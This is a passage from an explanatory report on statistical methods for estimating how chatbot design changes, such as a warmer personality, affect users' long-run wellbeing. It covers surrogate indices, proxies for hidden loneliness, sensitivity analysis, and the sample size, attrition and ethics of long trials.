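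1. Among people with equal engagement, those who score one point higher on Z score 0.333 points higher on W, and their later wellbeing is 0.167 lower. Both differences must come from loneliness, so a full unit of loneliness lowers wellbeing by 0.167 / 0.333 = 0.5.
2. Among people with equal Z, those with one more unit of engagement score 0.333 points higher on W, and their wellbeing is 0.067 lower. Their extra loneliness accounts for a loss of 0.333 × 0.5 = 0.167.
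3. Without that loss, their wellbeing would be 0.167 − 0.067 = 0.10 higher, which is the true effect of engagement.

Economists call this using Z as an instrument for W. The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 observational users, the margin of error is about 0.09, compared with 0.04 for the uncorrected slope. If loneliness accounted for 10% of the variation in Z instead of 50%, the firm would need five times as many users for the same precision.

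Extra measurements of engagement reduce measurement error but don't correct for hidden traits. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) studies a surrogate that firms can observe only through noisy measures such as clicks and session lengths. If the noise in each measure varies as much as the surrogate, one measure captures half of the surrogate's effect, four capture 80% and ten capture 91%. But the paper's model assumes that no hidden trait affects both the surrogate and the outcome. If one does, measuring engagement better only brings the estimate closer to the confounded slope.

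### The Proximal Surrogate Index

Hung and Chen turn the two-questionnaire idea into a general method, which doesn't require straight-line relationships. W and Z are proxies, or imperfect measurements of the hidden trait. The firm needs W in both the trial and the observational data, but Z only in the observational data. The proxies must meet different conditions:

- W may be related to later wellbeing in its own right. But among equally lonely users with the same recorded characteristics, it must be unrelated to engagement, to the chatbot version and to Z.
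- Z may affect engagement or be affected by it. But among users with the same loneliness, engagement and recorded characteristics, it must reveal nothing more about later wellbeing.
- Both must reflect every aspect of the hidden trait that matters, a condition called completeness. If the trait has three relevant levels, a yes/no proxy can't separate them.
- W must measure the trait in the same way in the trial and in the observational data. The relation of later wellbeing to engagement and the trait must also be the same in both.

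The firm then looks for a formula h, called the outcome bridge function, that predicts wellbeing from W, S and X. The formula must be right on average for every combination of Z, S and X in the observational data:

E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X]

In the linear example, h = 0.10S − 0.5W. The firm applies h to everyone in the trial and compares the arms. The warmer version raises engagement, S, by 0.2 and can't change W, which people reported beforehand. The estimated effect is therefore 0.10 × 0.2 = +0.02, which is correct.

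This formula predicts individuals poorly. An ordinary regression would give W a weight of only −0.167, because noise makes W a weaker predictor. With the full weight of −0.5, the noise in W makes the predictions slightly worse than giving everyone the average score. An analyst who chose between formulas by their accuracy on held-out users would therefore reject the one that estimates the effect correctly.

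An alternative, the surrogate bridge function, reweights the observational users. It calculates weights from Z, S and X so that, on average, the reweighted users match one arm of the trial in engagement, W and recorded characteristics. Under the conditions above, they then match it in loneliness too, so the weighted average of their actual wellbeing is an estimate of that arm's average long-run wellbeing. Hung and Chen also combine the two approaches in an estimator that can stay correct when one of the bridge functions is wrong.

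The method corrects for hidden traits but not for direct effects. If the warmer version also leads people to see less of their friends, and S doesn't measure that, the estimate will leave out the resulting loss of wellbeing. It will also leave out any effects the warmer version has on users after the trial ends.

Hung and Chen tested the method on data from a large randomised trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the participants at random, hid the later outcomes of one half and treated the other half as observational data. The surrogates were earnings and employment in years two and three.

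| Method | Effect on weekly earnings in year four | Effect on share of weeks employed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result | $15.30 | 2.9 points |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 | 0.8 points |
| Index with W and Z as ordinary controls | $7.30 | 0.8 points |
| Proximal Surrogate Index | $16.43 | 3.5 points |

The standard index found less than half the true effect, and adding the proxies as ordinary controls barely helped. Hung and Chen say this is because the index can't distinguish between two groups with low early earnings. Some people earned little because they were in training, which raised their later earnings, while others had lower ability and went on earning little.

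The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. The interval around $16.43 runs from about $1 to $32, so it includes the standard index's estimate. Splitting one trial at random also guaranteed that the two data sets were comparable, which a chatbot firm can't assume. The proxies were crude too. W was whether someone had a high school equivalency certificate, and Z was whether English was their mother tongue. Two yes/no answers can't capture much of a person's ability, so the estimate relies heavily on the assumption that the bridge function is linear.

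Hung and Chen also used the full trial data to check whether the programme still predicted earnings with the surrogates held constant. It predicted a difference of $8.60 a week. After they corrected for the hidden trait, the difference was close to zero, but its standard error had more than doubled to $9.50, so even a difference of $8.60 would not have been statistically significant.

### Which proxies could a chatbot firm use?

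The eight-item loneliness scale is a good candidate for W. People who give gloomy answers to every questionnaire will also score lower on the WHO-5 six months later, but the method allows W to be related to wellbeing in this way. The scale must not predict chatting except through loneliness. If it also picks up shyness, and shy people prefer chatbots, shyness is another hidden trait and needs its own proxies. Users in the observational data must have answered the scale before the weeks in which the firm measured their engagement, so a firm that starts asking now will wait more than six months for its first usable data.

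Z is harder to find. If it is a second loneliness questionnaire, its noise will probably be correlated with the noise in the first, because people who exaggerate on one tend to exaggerate on the other. In the linear example, a correlation of one third lowers the corrected slope from 0.10 to zero. The same habit can affect the WHO-5 answers. If the noise in Z has a correlation of only −0.11 with the part of later wellbeing that engagement and loneliness don't explain, the slope rises from 0.10 to 0.20.

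Usage logs avoid this problem because they don't depend on how people fill in questionnaires. Past engagement may influence current engagement through habit, but the conditions allow Z to have this effect. Past engagement also reflects free time, so the firm would need to add employment status to X, since some people may have time to chat because they lost their job.

Signs of loneliness in earlier conversations may work better. The classifiers that OpenAI and MIT used on ChatGPT conversations could detect these signs without another survey. The signs would fail as Z if people also wrote about griefs or illnesses that lower wellbeing later for reasons other than loneliness. A friend's rating of how lonely someone seems would avoid both problems, but a friend who notices the loneliness may start to call more often, which could itself affect wellbeing.

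The best pair is probably the loneliness scale as W and signs from past conversations as Z. The firm can't verify that they meet the conditions, because it would have to compare equally lonely people, and nobody has recorded how lonely they really are.

### When users choose the design themselves

Other methods can also deal with direct effects, but they need observational data that record which version each person had. A firm has such data if users can choose between personalities, or between voice and text, and it later surveys them about their wellbeing. It lacks such data if the warmer version is new, or if an update gave it to everyone on the same day. The version people chose must also match the one in the trial.

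Adjusting for recorded characteristics can be enough to correct the estimate for one outcome but not for another. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) describes a Windows feature that Microsoft switched on for a random group of devices while other users could opt in. In the trial, the feature made the event it targeted 43% less likely. The best estimate from the opt-in data was 54%, even after adjusting for detailed records of each device and its use. For a second outcome, the same adjustments recovered the trial result.

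Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2025), in *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator*, use the trial to measure how the people who choose a version differ from those who don't. Suppose users who chose a warm personality score 3 points lower on the WHO-5 at week four than users who chose a plain one, and 4 points lower at month six. But in a trial, the warm personality raises week-four scores by 1 point. The users who chose it must therefore be people who would have scored 4 points lower at week four than the other group if both had used the same version.

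Suppose also that, among users of the same chatbot personality, each extra point at week four goes with an extra half point at month six. The difference between the two groups of people then accounts for 4 × 0.5 = 2 points of the gap at month six, and harm from the warm personality accounts for the other 2. A standard surrogate index would have predicted a gain of 0.5 points.

The two estimates differ because the observational users kept the warm personality for six months. Their scores include its direct effects and its effects after week four, both of which a surrogate index leaves out. *Long-Term Quantile Treatment Effects with Combined Experimental and Observational Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from averages to quantiles. A firm could use this version to estimate how the warm personality changes the score below which the lowest tenth of users fall.

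The key assumption is latent unconfoundedness:

A ⊥ Y(a) | S(a), X in the observational data

Among people who would have the same week-four score on a given version, those who chose it must not differ from those who didn't in how they would fare on it later. That is, the week-four score must capture everything that influences both the choice and later wellbeing.

The correction was first applied to class size, in *Using Experiments to Correct for Selection in Observational Studies* (2020), an earlier version of the paper. In a Tennessee trial, small classes raised third-grade test scores by 0.157. But in New York school records, pupils in small classes scored 0.048 lower, probably because schools put struggling pupils in them. Small classes in New York also seemed to lower eighth-grade scores by 0.074, but the correction changed this to a gain of 0.061. The corrected estimate is more plausible,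 though the New York data contain no trial result to compare it with.

For a chatbot, latent unconfoundedness fails if loneliness affects the choice of personality and engagement only partly reveals it. Return to the linear example and suppose that people who choose the warm personality are 0.4 units lonelier. Their engagement is 0.6 units higher and their later wellbeing is 0.14 lower. The trial attributes 0.2 units of the extra engagement to the personality, which leaves 0.4 for differences between people. Multiplying by the slope in the logs gives 0.4 × (−0.15) = −0.06, so the estimated effect is

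−0.14 − (−0.06) = −0.08

The true effect is +0.02, and even the standard index, at −0.03, comes closer.

Researchers could instead assume that the difference between the groups affects short-term and long-term outcomes equally. *A Bracketing Relationship for Long-Term Policy Evaluation* (2024) calls this equi-confounding bias and presents it as the main alternative to latent unconfoundedness. Under this assumption, the whole 4-point gap at month six in the WHO-5 example would come from who chose the warm personality, and the personality's effect would be zero instead of −2. Researchers can't tell from the data which assumption is right.

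### Measuring engagement three times

*Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination*, by Imbens, Kallus, Mao and Wang, allows the same hidden traits to affect users' choice of chatbot version, their short-term outcomes and their later wellbeing. The method uses the short-term outcomes as proxies for these traits, so the firm doesn't have to find other proxies. The firm does need to know which version each user in the observational data had.

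A chatbot firm could measure engagement in weeks 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The earliest measurement then serves as Z and the latest as W. Unlike the proxies in Hung and Chen's method, both may depend on which version of the chatbot people have.

Suppose that in the linear example engagement in each period equals 0.2A + U plus fresh noise, and that engagement in weeks 5–6 is what affects later wellbeing. The outcome bridge function is

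h = −0.40 × engagement in weeks 5–6 + 0.10A

Engagement has a negative weight because it mostly indicates loneliness. The engagement that the warm personality caused doesn't indicate loneliness, so the term for A compensates for it. In the trial, the warm personality raises engagement by 0.2, so the estimated effect is −0.40 × 0.2 + 0.10 = +0.02. This is correct, and it would still be correct if the personality also affected wellbeing directly.

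For this to work, engagement in weeks 1–2 must be related to later engagement and wellbeing only through what is measured in weeks 3–4, the hidden trait and recorded characteristics. For example, someone who loses their job in week one might chat a lot that week, cope well for a month and run out of money in month five. Adding more measurements to weeks 3–4 could capture such cases, but if those measurements already reveal most of the hidden trait, the earliest and latest ones add little information about it and the correction becomes unreliable.

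The researchers tested the method on the GAIN job-training data, using San Diego as the trial and Riverside as the observational data. They removed some Riverside participants so that education was related to who got the training, then hid education from the analysis. Their estimates had smaller errors than those from methods that ignore persistent traits. However, education was an easy hidden trait to correct for because it had four levels, and each proxy also had four possible values, based on whether someone had a job in each of two successive quarters. Nobody knows how many levels a chatbot user's loneliness has, or how many other traits matter.

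### Asking more in the trial

A firm can't go back and ask old users better questions, but it can choose what to ask in a new trial. Kawato (2026), in *What Should an Experiment Measure?*, gives three rules for a firm whose observational data record the version, the long-run outcome and a coarse measurement of the trait taken after people started using their version:

1. Take the same coarse measurement in the trial.
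2. Also measure the trait in enough detail that, once the firm knows the result, the coarse answer says nothing more about who chooses the version or how they fare later.
3. Don't distinguish more levels of the trait than the coarse measurement can separate.

Suppose the firm's old survey asked people at week four whether they often feel left out. In the trial, the firm asks the same question and also interviews people to find out whether they are lonely. In the warm arm, 40% are lonely. Of these, 80% answer yes to the survey question, compared with 20% of those who aren't lonely.

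In the observational data, 21.6% of all users chose the warm personality and answered yes, while 14.4% chose it and answered no. If p is the share of lonely people who choose it and q is the share of others who do, then

0.32p + 0.12q = 0.216

0.08p + 0.48q = 0.144

The solution is p = 60% and q = 20%. The firm can use these values to work out that 89% of the users of the warm personality who answered yes are lonely, as are 33% of those who answered no. If the yes group averages 47.2 on the WHO-5 at month six and the no group averages 58.3, lonely users of the warm personality must average 45 and those who aren't lonely 65.

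| Method | Estimated mean wellbeing if everyone had the warm personality |
|---|---|
| Average of those who chose it | 51.7 |
| Adjusting for the survey question alone | 53.4 |
| Kawato's method | 57.0 |

The last figure is 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 65, because 40% of people in the warm arm are lonely. The firm repeats the calculation for the plain personality and takes the difference between the two results. The third rule matters here because a yes/no question gives only two equations, which the firm couldn't solve if the interview sorted people into three groups.

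Like the other methods that use people's own choices, this one includes direct effects and continued exposure. It still assumes that the interview captures every trait that influences both the choice and later wellbeing, and that the survey answer adds no information once the firm knows the interview result. The firm can't test the second assumption for later wellbeing, because no data set contains both the interviews and the month-six scores.

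Kawato tested it in the Job Corps data, where it failed. The detailed measurement was earnings in year three, and the coarse one was the share of weeks worked. Among people in the same year-three earnings category, those who had worked different shares of the year earned different amounts in year four.

Kawato therefore also calculates bounds without this assumption. The firm still knows how likely lonely and other users are to choose the warm personality, but not which of the users who answered yes are lonely. It calculates the highest and lowest averages that any pairing of loneliness with wellbeing scores could produce. For Job Corps, these bounds included both gains and losses. When Kawato added the assumption that people in a higher earnings category in year three don't earn less on average in year four, the bounds included only gains.

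### What the trial can't supply

A firm can't learn anything about month six from a trial that ends at week four unless it assumes something about how the two are related. Obradović (2025), in *Identification of Long-Term Treatment Effects via Temporal Links, Observational, and Experimental Data*, proves that without such an assumption, adding a short trial to observational data doesn't narrow the range of possible long-run effects. If the assumption is wrong, adding the trial can make the estimate worse. When the range from the observational data alone misses the true effect, the combined data give a range inside that one, which can't be any closer to the truth.

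Obradović also notes that latent unconfoundedness conflicts with common models in which people choose what they expect to suit them. This is a serious problem when applying the assumption to personality settings, since people presumably pick a warm chatbot because they expect to like it.

Obradović instead proposes weaker assumptions about the outcomes. One is that people with better short-term outcomes don't have worse long-term outcomes on average. This seems reasonable if the short-term outcome is week-four wellbeing, but if it is message count, the firm doesn't know whether to assume that higher counts go with better or worse long-term outcomes. Another is that the relation between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same under both versions. That would fail if a warm chatbot improved people's mood while they were chatting but did less for other parts of their lives.

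Such assumptions usually give a range instead of a single number. When Obradović applied them to Head Start, an American preschool programme, the estimated reduction in the chance of repeating a school year was between 1.2% and 5.3%. A firm might get a range that includes both harm and benefit. It would then need stronger assumptions to decide from its data whether to launch the warmer version.

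## How can an estimate be checked, and what would a direct long trial take?

A firm can test the assumptions behind a surrogate index once it has month-six answers from even one randomised trial. Most of the platform experts in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that validating an index requires some long experiments, and that even a few are very informative.

### Comparing the forecast with month six

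Suppose the firm keeps its trial of the warmer version going for six months and then surveys both arms. It can compare the measured effect with the index's week-four forecast. It can also regress Y on A, S and X. If surrogacy holds, the coefficient on A is zero.

In the linear model where lonely people chat more, the regression gives

Y = −0.15S + 0.05A + noise

The index forecast an effect of −0.03 and the trial finds +0.02, so the leftover coefficient of +0.05 accounts for the whole gap.

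In this model, the 0.05 comes entirely from collider bias, so it would be a mistake to read it as a direct benefit of warmth. Yang and colleagues warn against using this regression to test for direct effects for that reason. The firm learns that its index is off by 0.05, but not whether it should measure another surrogate or another trait.

Liu and colleagues ran this kind of check on the HIV trial. Among patients with the same week-20 cell count and recorded characteristics, those on the other treatments averaged about 37 more cells at week 96 than those on zidovudine alone. They applied their formula to such gaps and predicted that assuming surrogacy would lower the estimated effect by 31.2 cells. The actual difference was 30.6 cells.

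The comparison with the forecast also tests comparability, so a mismatch has more possible causes. Armendariz and Huber (2026), in *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies*, point out that trial and observational estimates can disagree because of hidden traits, different effects in the two groups of people, or both. They suggest first comparing several trials with each other. If warmth had the same effect on similar people in a British and an American trial, differing effects would be less likely to explain a mismatch with the logs.

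The firm can get an earlier warning by testing whether week-two surrogates predict wellbeing at week eight. Athey and colleagues used intermediate outcomes in this way when studying job training. If the week-eight forecast is wrong, the firm has reason to distrust the month-six forecast too, but an accurate week-eight forecast wouldn't rule out harm that starts in month three.

### What a pass shows

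An index can pass because two errors cancel. Suppose the warmer version also reduces the time people spend with friends, which lowers wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations. The true effect is then −0.03, which matches the forecast, so the leftover coefficient is zero. If the firm next improves the chatbot's memory, and this raises engagement by the same amount without affecting friendships, the index's forecast will again be −0.03, but the true effect will be +0.02.

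*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) notes that an accurate forecast in one trial doesn't imply accurate forecasts in others, and recommends studying how the errors vary across trials. *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, by Bernard, Lee and Wang, tests the method on nine long-running trials in development economics. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched measured long-run effects.

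Passing the test also means little if the trial was small. With 1,000 completed surveys per arm, the test would detect a leftover coefficient of 0.05 only about one time in five. Otherwise, the firm would find "no significant violation" in an index that gives the wrong sign. The firm would need about 6,000 surveys per arm to detect the problem 80% of the time.

A better approach is to decide beforehand how large an error would be acceptable, then check whether the confidence interval for the gap rules out anything larger. To rule out errors above 0.02 standard deviations, the firm would need about 18,000 surveys per arm even if the estimated gap were zero. Validating an index can therefore take as many people as measuring the effect directly, so it is worthwhile mainly if the firm will reuse the index for many similar changes.

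### How wrong would the assumptions have to be?

Without month-six data, the firm can still use sensitivity analysis to work out what would overturn its forecast. In the running example, the firm estimates a slope of −0.15 and forecasts an effect of −0.03. For the true effect to be positive, a hidden trait must account for more than the entire slope. The table shows how harmful the trait would have to be, depending on how much of the variation in engagement it explains.

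| Share of engagement explained by the trait | Loss of wellbeing per standard deviation of the trait that brings the forecast to zero |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 standard deviations (19 WHO-5 points) |
| 10% | 0.67 (13 points) |
| 25% | 0.42 (8 points) |
| 50% | 0.30 (6 points) |

Loneliness in the example explains 50% of engagement and costs 10 points, so it is more than strong enough to reverse the sign.

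Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, propose reporting a robustness value. Here it is about 19%, which means that a trait would bring the slope to zero if it explained about 19% of the variation in engagement and about 19% of the variation in wellbeing that engagement leaves unexplained.

Whether 19% is a lot depends on how much such traits usually explain. A trait only weakly related to engagement couldn't reverse this forecast, however much it affected wellbeing. In the ChatGPT trial, people's initial social lives explained less than 1% of the variation in use, but that figure is probably too low for ordinary users. The firm should therefore look for benchmarks in its own data, such as how much of the variation in use a loneliness questionnaire explains.

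The firm should ask what would reverse the sign of the estimated effect, as well as what would bring the effect to zero. Masten and Poirier (2022) show that, on a widely reported measure called Oster's delta, hidden variables can reverse the sign of an estimate much more easily than they can bring the estimate to zero, so a large delta can be falsely reassuring.

Direct effects are simpler. If warmth improved wellbeing by more than 0.03 standard deviations (0.6 WHO-5 points) without changing engagement, the forecast would have the wrong sign. Athey and colleagues derive a more general range. If treated and control users with the same surrogates and characteristics differ in later wellbeing by at most c, the true effect lies within

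forecast ± c × E[w(S, X)]

where w is the weight from the bias formula given earlier. It averages close to 1 in the example because the version barely changes engagement. With c = 0.05, the range is therefore about −0.08 to +0.02.

The analysis is only as reliable as the value chosen for c. If wellbeing had no upper or lower limit and c could be anything, the data could not rule out an effect of any size. The best guide to choosing c is probably the leftover gaps in earlier long trials of similar changes.

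In a related test on their WeChat experiments, Huang and colleagues added an artificial path from the treatment to the outcome and found that their method's errors barely changed when the path was weak. The method therefore tolerates small violations, but we can't tell from this test whether the real violations are small.

### Why the interval is too narrow

A sensitivity analysis is especially important because an index's confidence interval can look convincing even when the forecast is wrong. With 1,000 users per arm and a slope learned from very large logs, the interval around the forecast of −0.03 runs from about −0.05 to −0.01, which excludes both zero and the true effect of +0.02. A direct estimate from the same number of people would have an interval more than four times as wide.

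The index's interval is narrow because predicted scores vary less than real ones. If the surrogates had no relation to wellbeing, the index would give everyone the same score and forecast an effect of zero with almost no uncertainty.

Some of the gain in precision is real if the assumptions hold. In the job-training data, Athey and colleagues found that using six quarters of surrogates reduced standard errors by 35%. But a standard error measures only how much the forecast would vary between samples, so it doesn't include any error that is the same in every sample.

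In the linear example, a direct trial with about 800 completed surveys per arm would have a standard error of 0.05, as large as the index's bias. The trial would need more surveys than this for its estimate to usually be closer to the truth than the index. The firm can't calculate this threshold for its own index unless it knows the bias. Sigerson and colleagues also report that false precision has a practical drawback, because managers can lose a lot of trust when a later result contradicts a confident forecast.

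### Estimating an effect and choosing a version

A firm that only has to choose between two versions doesn't need the exact size of the effect. Yang and colleagues show that a biased index leads to the same choice as the true effect if it has the same sign. If the sign is wrong, the loss equals the size of the true effect. In the linear example, shelving the warmer version would leave users' WHO-5 scores an average of 0.4 points lower than releasing it would.

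This helps explain why biased indices can be useful to platforms. Two organisations in the workshop reported that effects on their observational indices correlated highly with long-term effects. Zhang and colleagues found that Netflix's two-week forecasts also usually led to the right conclusion, though for viewing rather than wellbeing.

A biased index is more likely to get the sign wrong for wellbeing because the true effects are probably small. Yang and colleagues note that this risk is greatest when many effects are close to zero. Even large changes to social media feeds typically move broad wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so a bias of 0.05 could reverse the sign of many of these effects.

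Ranking several designs is safer only if the index makes about the same error for each. In the linear example the error grows with engagement, so the index would rank the designs in exactly the wrong order. The firm also needs to know the size of the effect if it has to weigh wellbeing against something else, such as the cost of running the new version.

A biased index could still help the firm decide which designs to test for longer. If a version raises dependence and lowers week-four wellbeing, the warning may be false, and the firm would then run a long trial it didn't need. But launching the version without that trial might harm millions of people. A reassuring forecast should count for less than a warning, especially if the version is unlike anything the firm has tested before.

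### How many people would a long trial need?

For a trial with equal arms, an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the 5% level requires

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

completed surveys per arm, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The last column assumes that 30% of the people invited answer.

| Effect (standard deviations) | WHO-5 points | Completed surveys per arm | Invitations per arm |
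|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 390 | 1,300 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 1,600 | 5,200 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 6,300 | 21,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 39,000 | 131,000 |

If one user in ten lost ten points, the average loss would be one point, so 0.05 is a reasonable target. To detect an effect of that size, a firm with five million users would have to invite less than 1% of them across both arms. Detecting an effect of 0.02 would mean inviting about 5%. Larger services would need only a very small share of their users, since Kirk and colleagues put the combined users of services offering AI companions, such as Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, in the hundreds of millions.

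Asking about wellbeing before the trial would reduce these numbers. If the starting score correlates at 0.7 with the month-six score, adjusting for it removes about half of the variation in the month-six score, and the trial to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations needs 3,200 completed surveys per arm. That correlation is plausible, because in the year-long Character.AI study, people who were one standard deviation happier at the start were about 0.75 standard deviations happier at follow-up.

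### What makes a long trial difficult

The hardest problem is probably that different people drop out of each arm. Suppose the warmer version has no effect, and half the people in each arm score 70 while the other half score 50. In the control arm, 30% of both groups answer. In the treated arm, 30% of the happier people answer but so do 33% of the unhappier ones, perhaps because they feel more loyal to a warm chatbot. The treated average is then

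(0.30 × 70 + 0.33 × 50) / 0.63 = 59.5

instead of 60. The apparent loss of half a point is larger than the effect that the trial with 39,000 surveys per arm is meant to detect, and inviting more people wouldn't remove it.

Paying people to answer would help more. In the four-week British trial, 89% of participants completed the study, and 87% completed the companion study, which surveyed people a month after a single conversation. If 89% answered, the firm would need to recruit only about 7,100 people per arm to detect an effect of 0.05. But fewer people might complete a six-month trial, and people who join paid studies may use chatbots differently from other customers. The firm could also try harder to reach a random sample of those who don't answer, to learn how they differ from those who do.

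People in the control arm may also use another provider's warm chatbot. This is realistic, because a third of the British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial. If a quarter of the control arm gets equally warm conversations elsewhere, and the treated arm does not increase its use of such products, an effect of 0.05 shrinks to about 0.0375. Detecting the smaller effect takes around 11,000 surveys per arm instead of 6,300.

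Whether this is an error depends on what the firm wants to know. If it wants to know what launching its own version would do, the use of rival products is part of the answer, but if it wants to know how warmth affects people, the comparison understates the effect. People with two accounts who see both versions are a problem for either question.

Consent also affects who takes part, so the results apply to people willing to join a study of their wellbeing, who may be more or less vulnerable than other users. The firm should ask for consent before assigning versions, so that the two arms still start out alike on average. Kirk and colleagues had ethics approval, informed consent and continuous welfare monitoring, which shows that researchers can run such a trial responsibly for a month.

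Keeping people on a version that might be harming them is harder to justify for six months than for a short trial. The firm needs rules for stopping the trial, written in advance and preferably applied by people with no stake in the launch. If it stops at the first small drop in wellbeing, it will never learn whether the drop would have lasted, but waiting for a clear average effect may leave a few people in serious trouble. It can partly address this by moving people who show signs of distress to the old version, while continuing to survey them and counting them in their original arm.

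Launching without a long trial may also be worse for users. A firm that launches after two weeks gives the same suspect version to millions of people and has no control group for measuring its effects on them.

### Combining short and long measurements

The firm can make a quick forecast and also run a slow trial. It could randomly assign a large group of users to the versions, collect usage data from everyone who agrees, and invite a random subsample to complete the WHO-5 and short scales of loneliness, dependence and time with friends at the start, at week four and at week 26. At week four, it would record its forecast before making a provisional decision. If it launched the warmer version, it would keep the subsample's control group on the old version until week 26.

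Researchers could then use the month-six answers to estimate the effect directly, test the forecast and help build the next index. The answers would include some from people who had used the warmer version for six months, a group missing from the original logs.

The firm can also use week-four answers to make the direct estimate more precise without assuming surrogacy. Suppose 20,000 people per arm answer at week four, and the firm gets month-six answers from a random 6,300 of them. In each arm separately, it fits the relation between week-four and month-six scores, predicts month-six scores for all 20,000 people, and uses the actual month-six answers to correct any average error in the predictions. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, the estimate is about as precise as one from 9,500 month-six answers per arm.

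In the HIV trial, which also had missing final measurements, this approach left the estimate at 62 cells and reduced its standard error from 9.6 to 9.2. Assuming surrogacy appeared to offer a much larger gain in precision, but it halved the estimate. Liu and colleagues also show that it helps to include measurements that predict the outcome, while those that only predict who will answer can make the estimate less precise. Whether someone opens the firm's emails might only predict who will answer.

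They also propose averaging the direct estimate and the index, with more weight on the index when the two are close. For the HIV trial, this gave the index a weight of only 8%. In simulations with 1,000 people, the resulting intervals were sometimes too narrow when surrogacy failed moderately, because the sample was too small to detect the bias clearly. The problem disappeared with 20,000 people. A chatbot firm with a small survey could easily have the same problem.

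### Harm that an average hides

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect could miss serious harm. Suppose the warmer version lowers the wellbeing of 1% of users by 30 points and raises everyone else's by 0.3 points. The average effect is almost zero, but if the firm has five million users, 50,000 of them are much worse off. In the British trial, for example, warmth made signs of dependency slightly more common without changing average emotional health.

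Looking at a subgroup can make such harm much easier to find. If everyone harmed belongs to the 5% of users who were isolated before the trial, then a fifth of that group loses 30 points and the group's average falls by almost 6. The firm could detect this with roughly 200 completed surveys per arm from isolated users, so it should invite more of them.

The firm has to choose the subgroup in advance, because testing 20 subgroups at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average even if the version affected nobody. It must also define the subgroup by pre-trial characteristics. Comparing heavy users in the two arms would bring back collider bias, since the version affects who becomes a heavy user.

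If the firm doesn't know who is at risk, it can compare quantiles between the arms, such as the score below which the lowest tenth of users fall. In the example, where scores follow a bell curve around 60 and the harm is unrelated to how happy people were beforehand, this score drops by about a quarter of a point even though the average stays the same. Detecting that drop would take around 280,000 completed surveys per arm, so comparing quantiles can't replace knowing which users to watch.

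In their paper on long-term quantile effects, Liu and colleagues construct confidence bands that cover a whole range of quantiles at once. These bands account for the possibility that an analyst may look along the curve and pick out the worst point. The method relies on latent unconfoundedness, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

Quantiles also describe groups rather than individuals. If some unhappy people improved and as many happy people took their places, every quantile could stay the same. The firm can't observe how each person would have fared with the other version, but it can survey people before the trial and compare how many in each arm have a large drop in wellbeing.

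Surveys are unlikely to capture the rarest harms, such as a mental health crisis. If a new version doubled the rate of crises from 1 to 2 per 10,000 users, the firm would need to follow about 235,000 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The firm could search all of these users' conversations for signs of a crisis, with their consent, but people may be more willing to mention a crisis to a warmer chatbot. It would therefore need a record that doesn't depend on what people tell the chatbot, such as hospital admissions.
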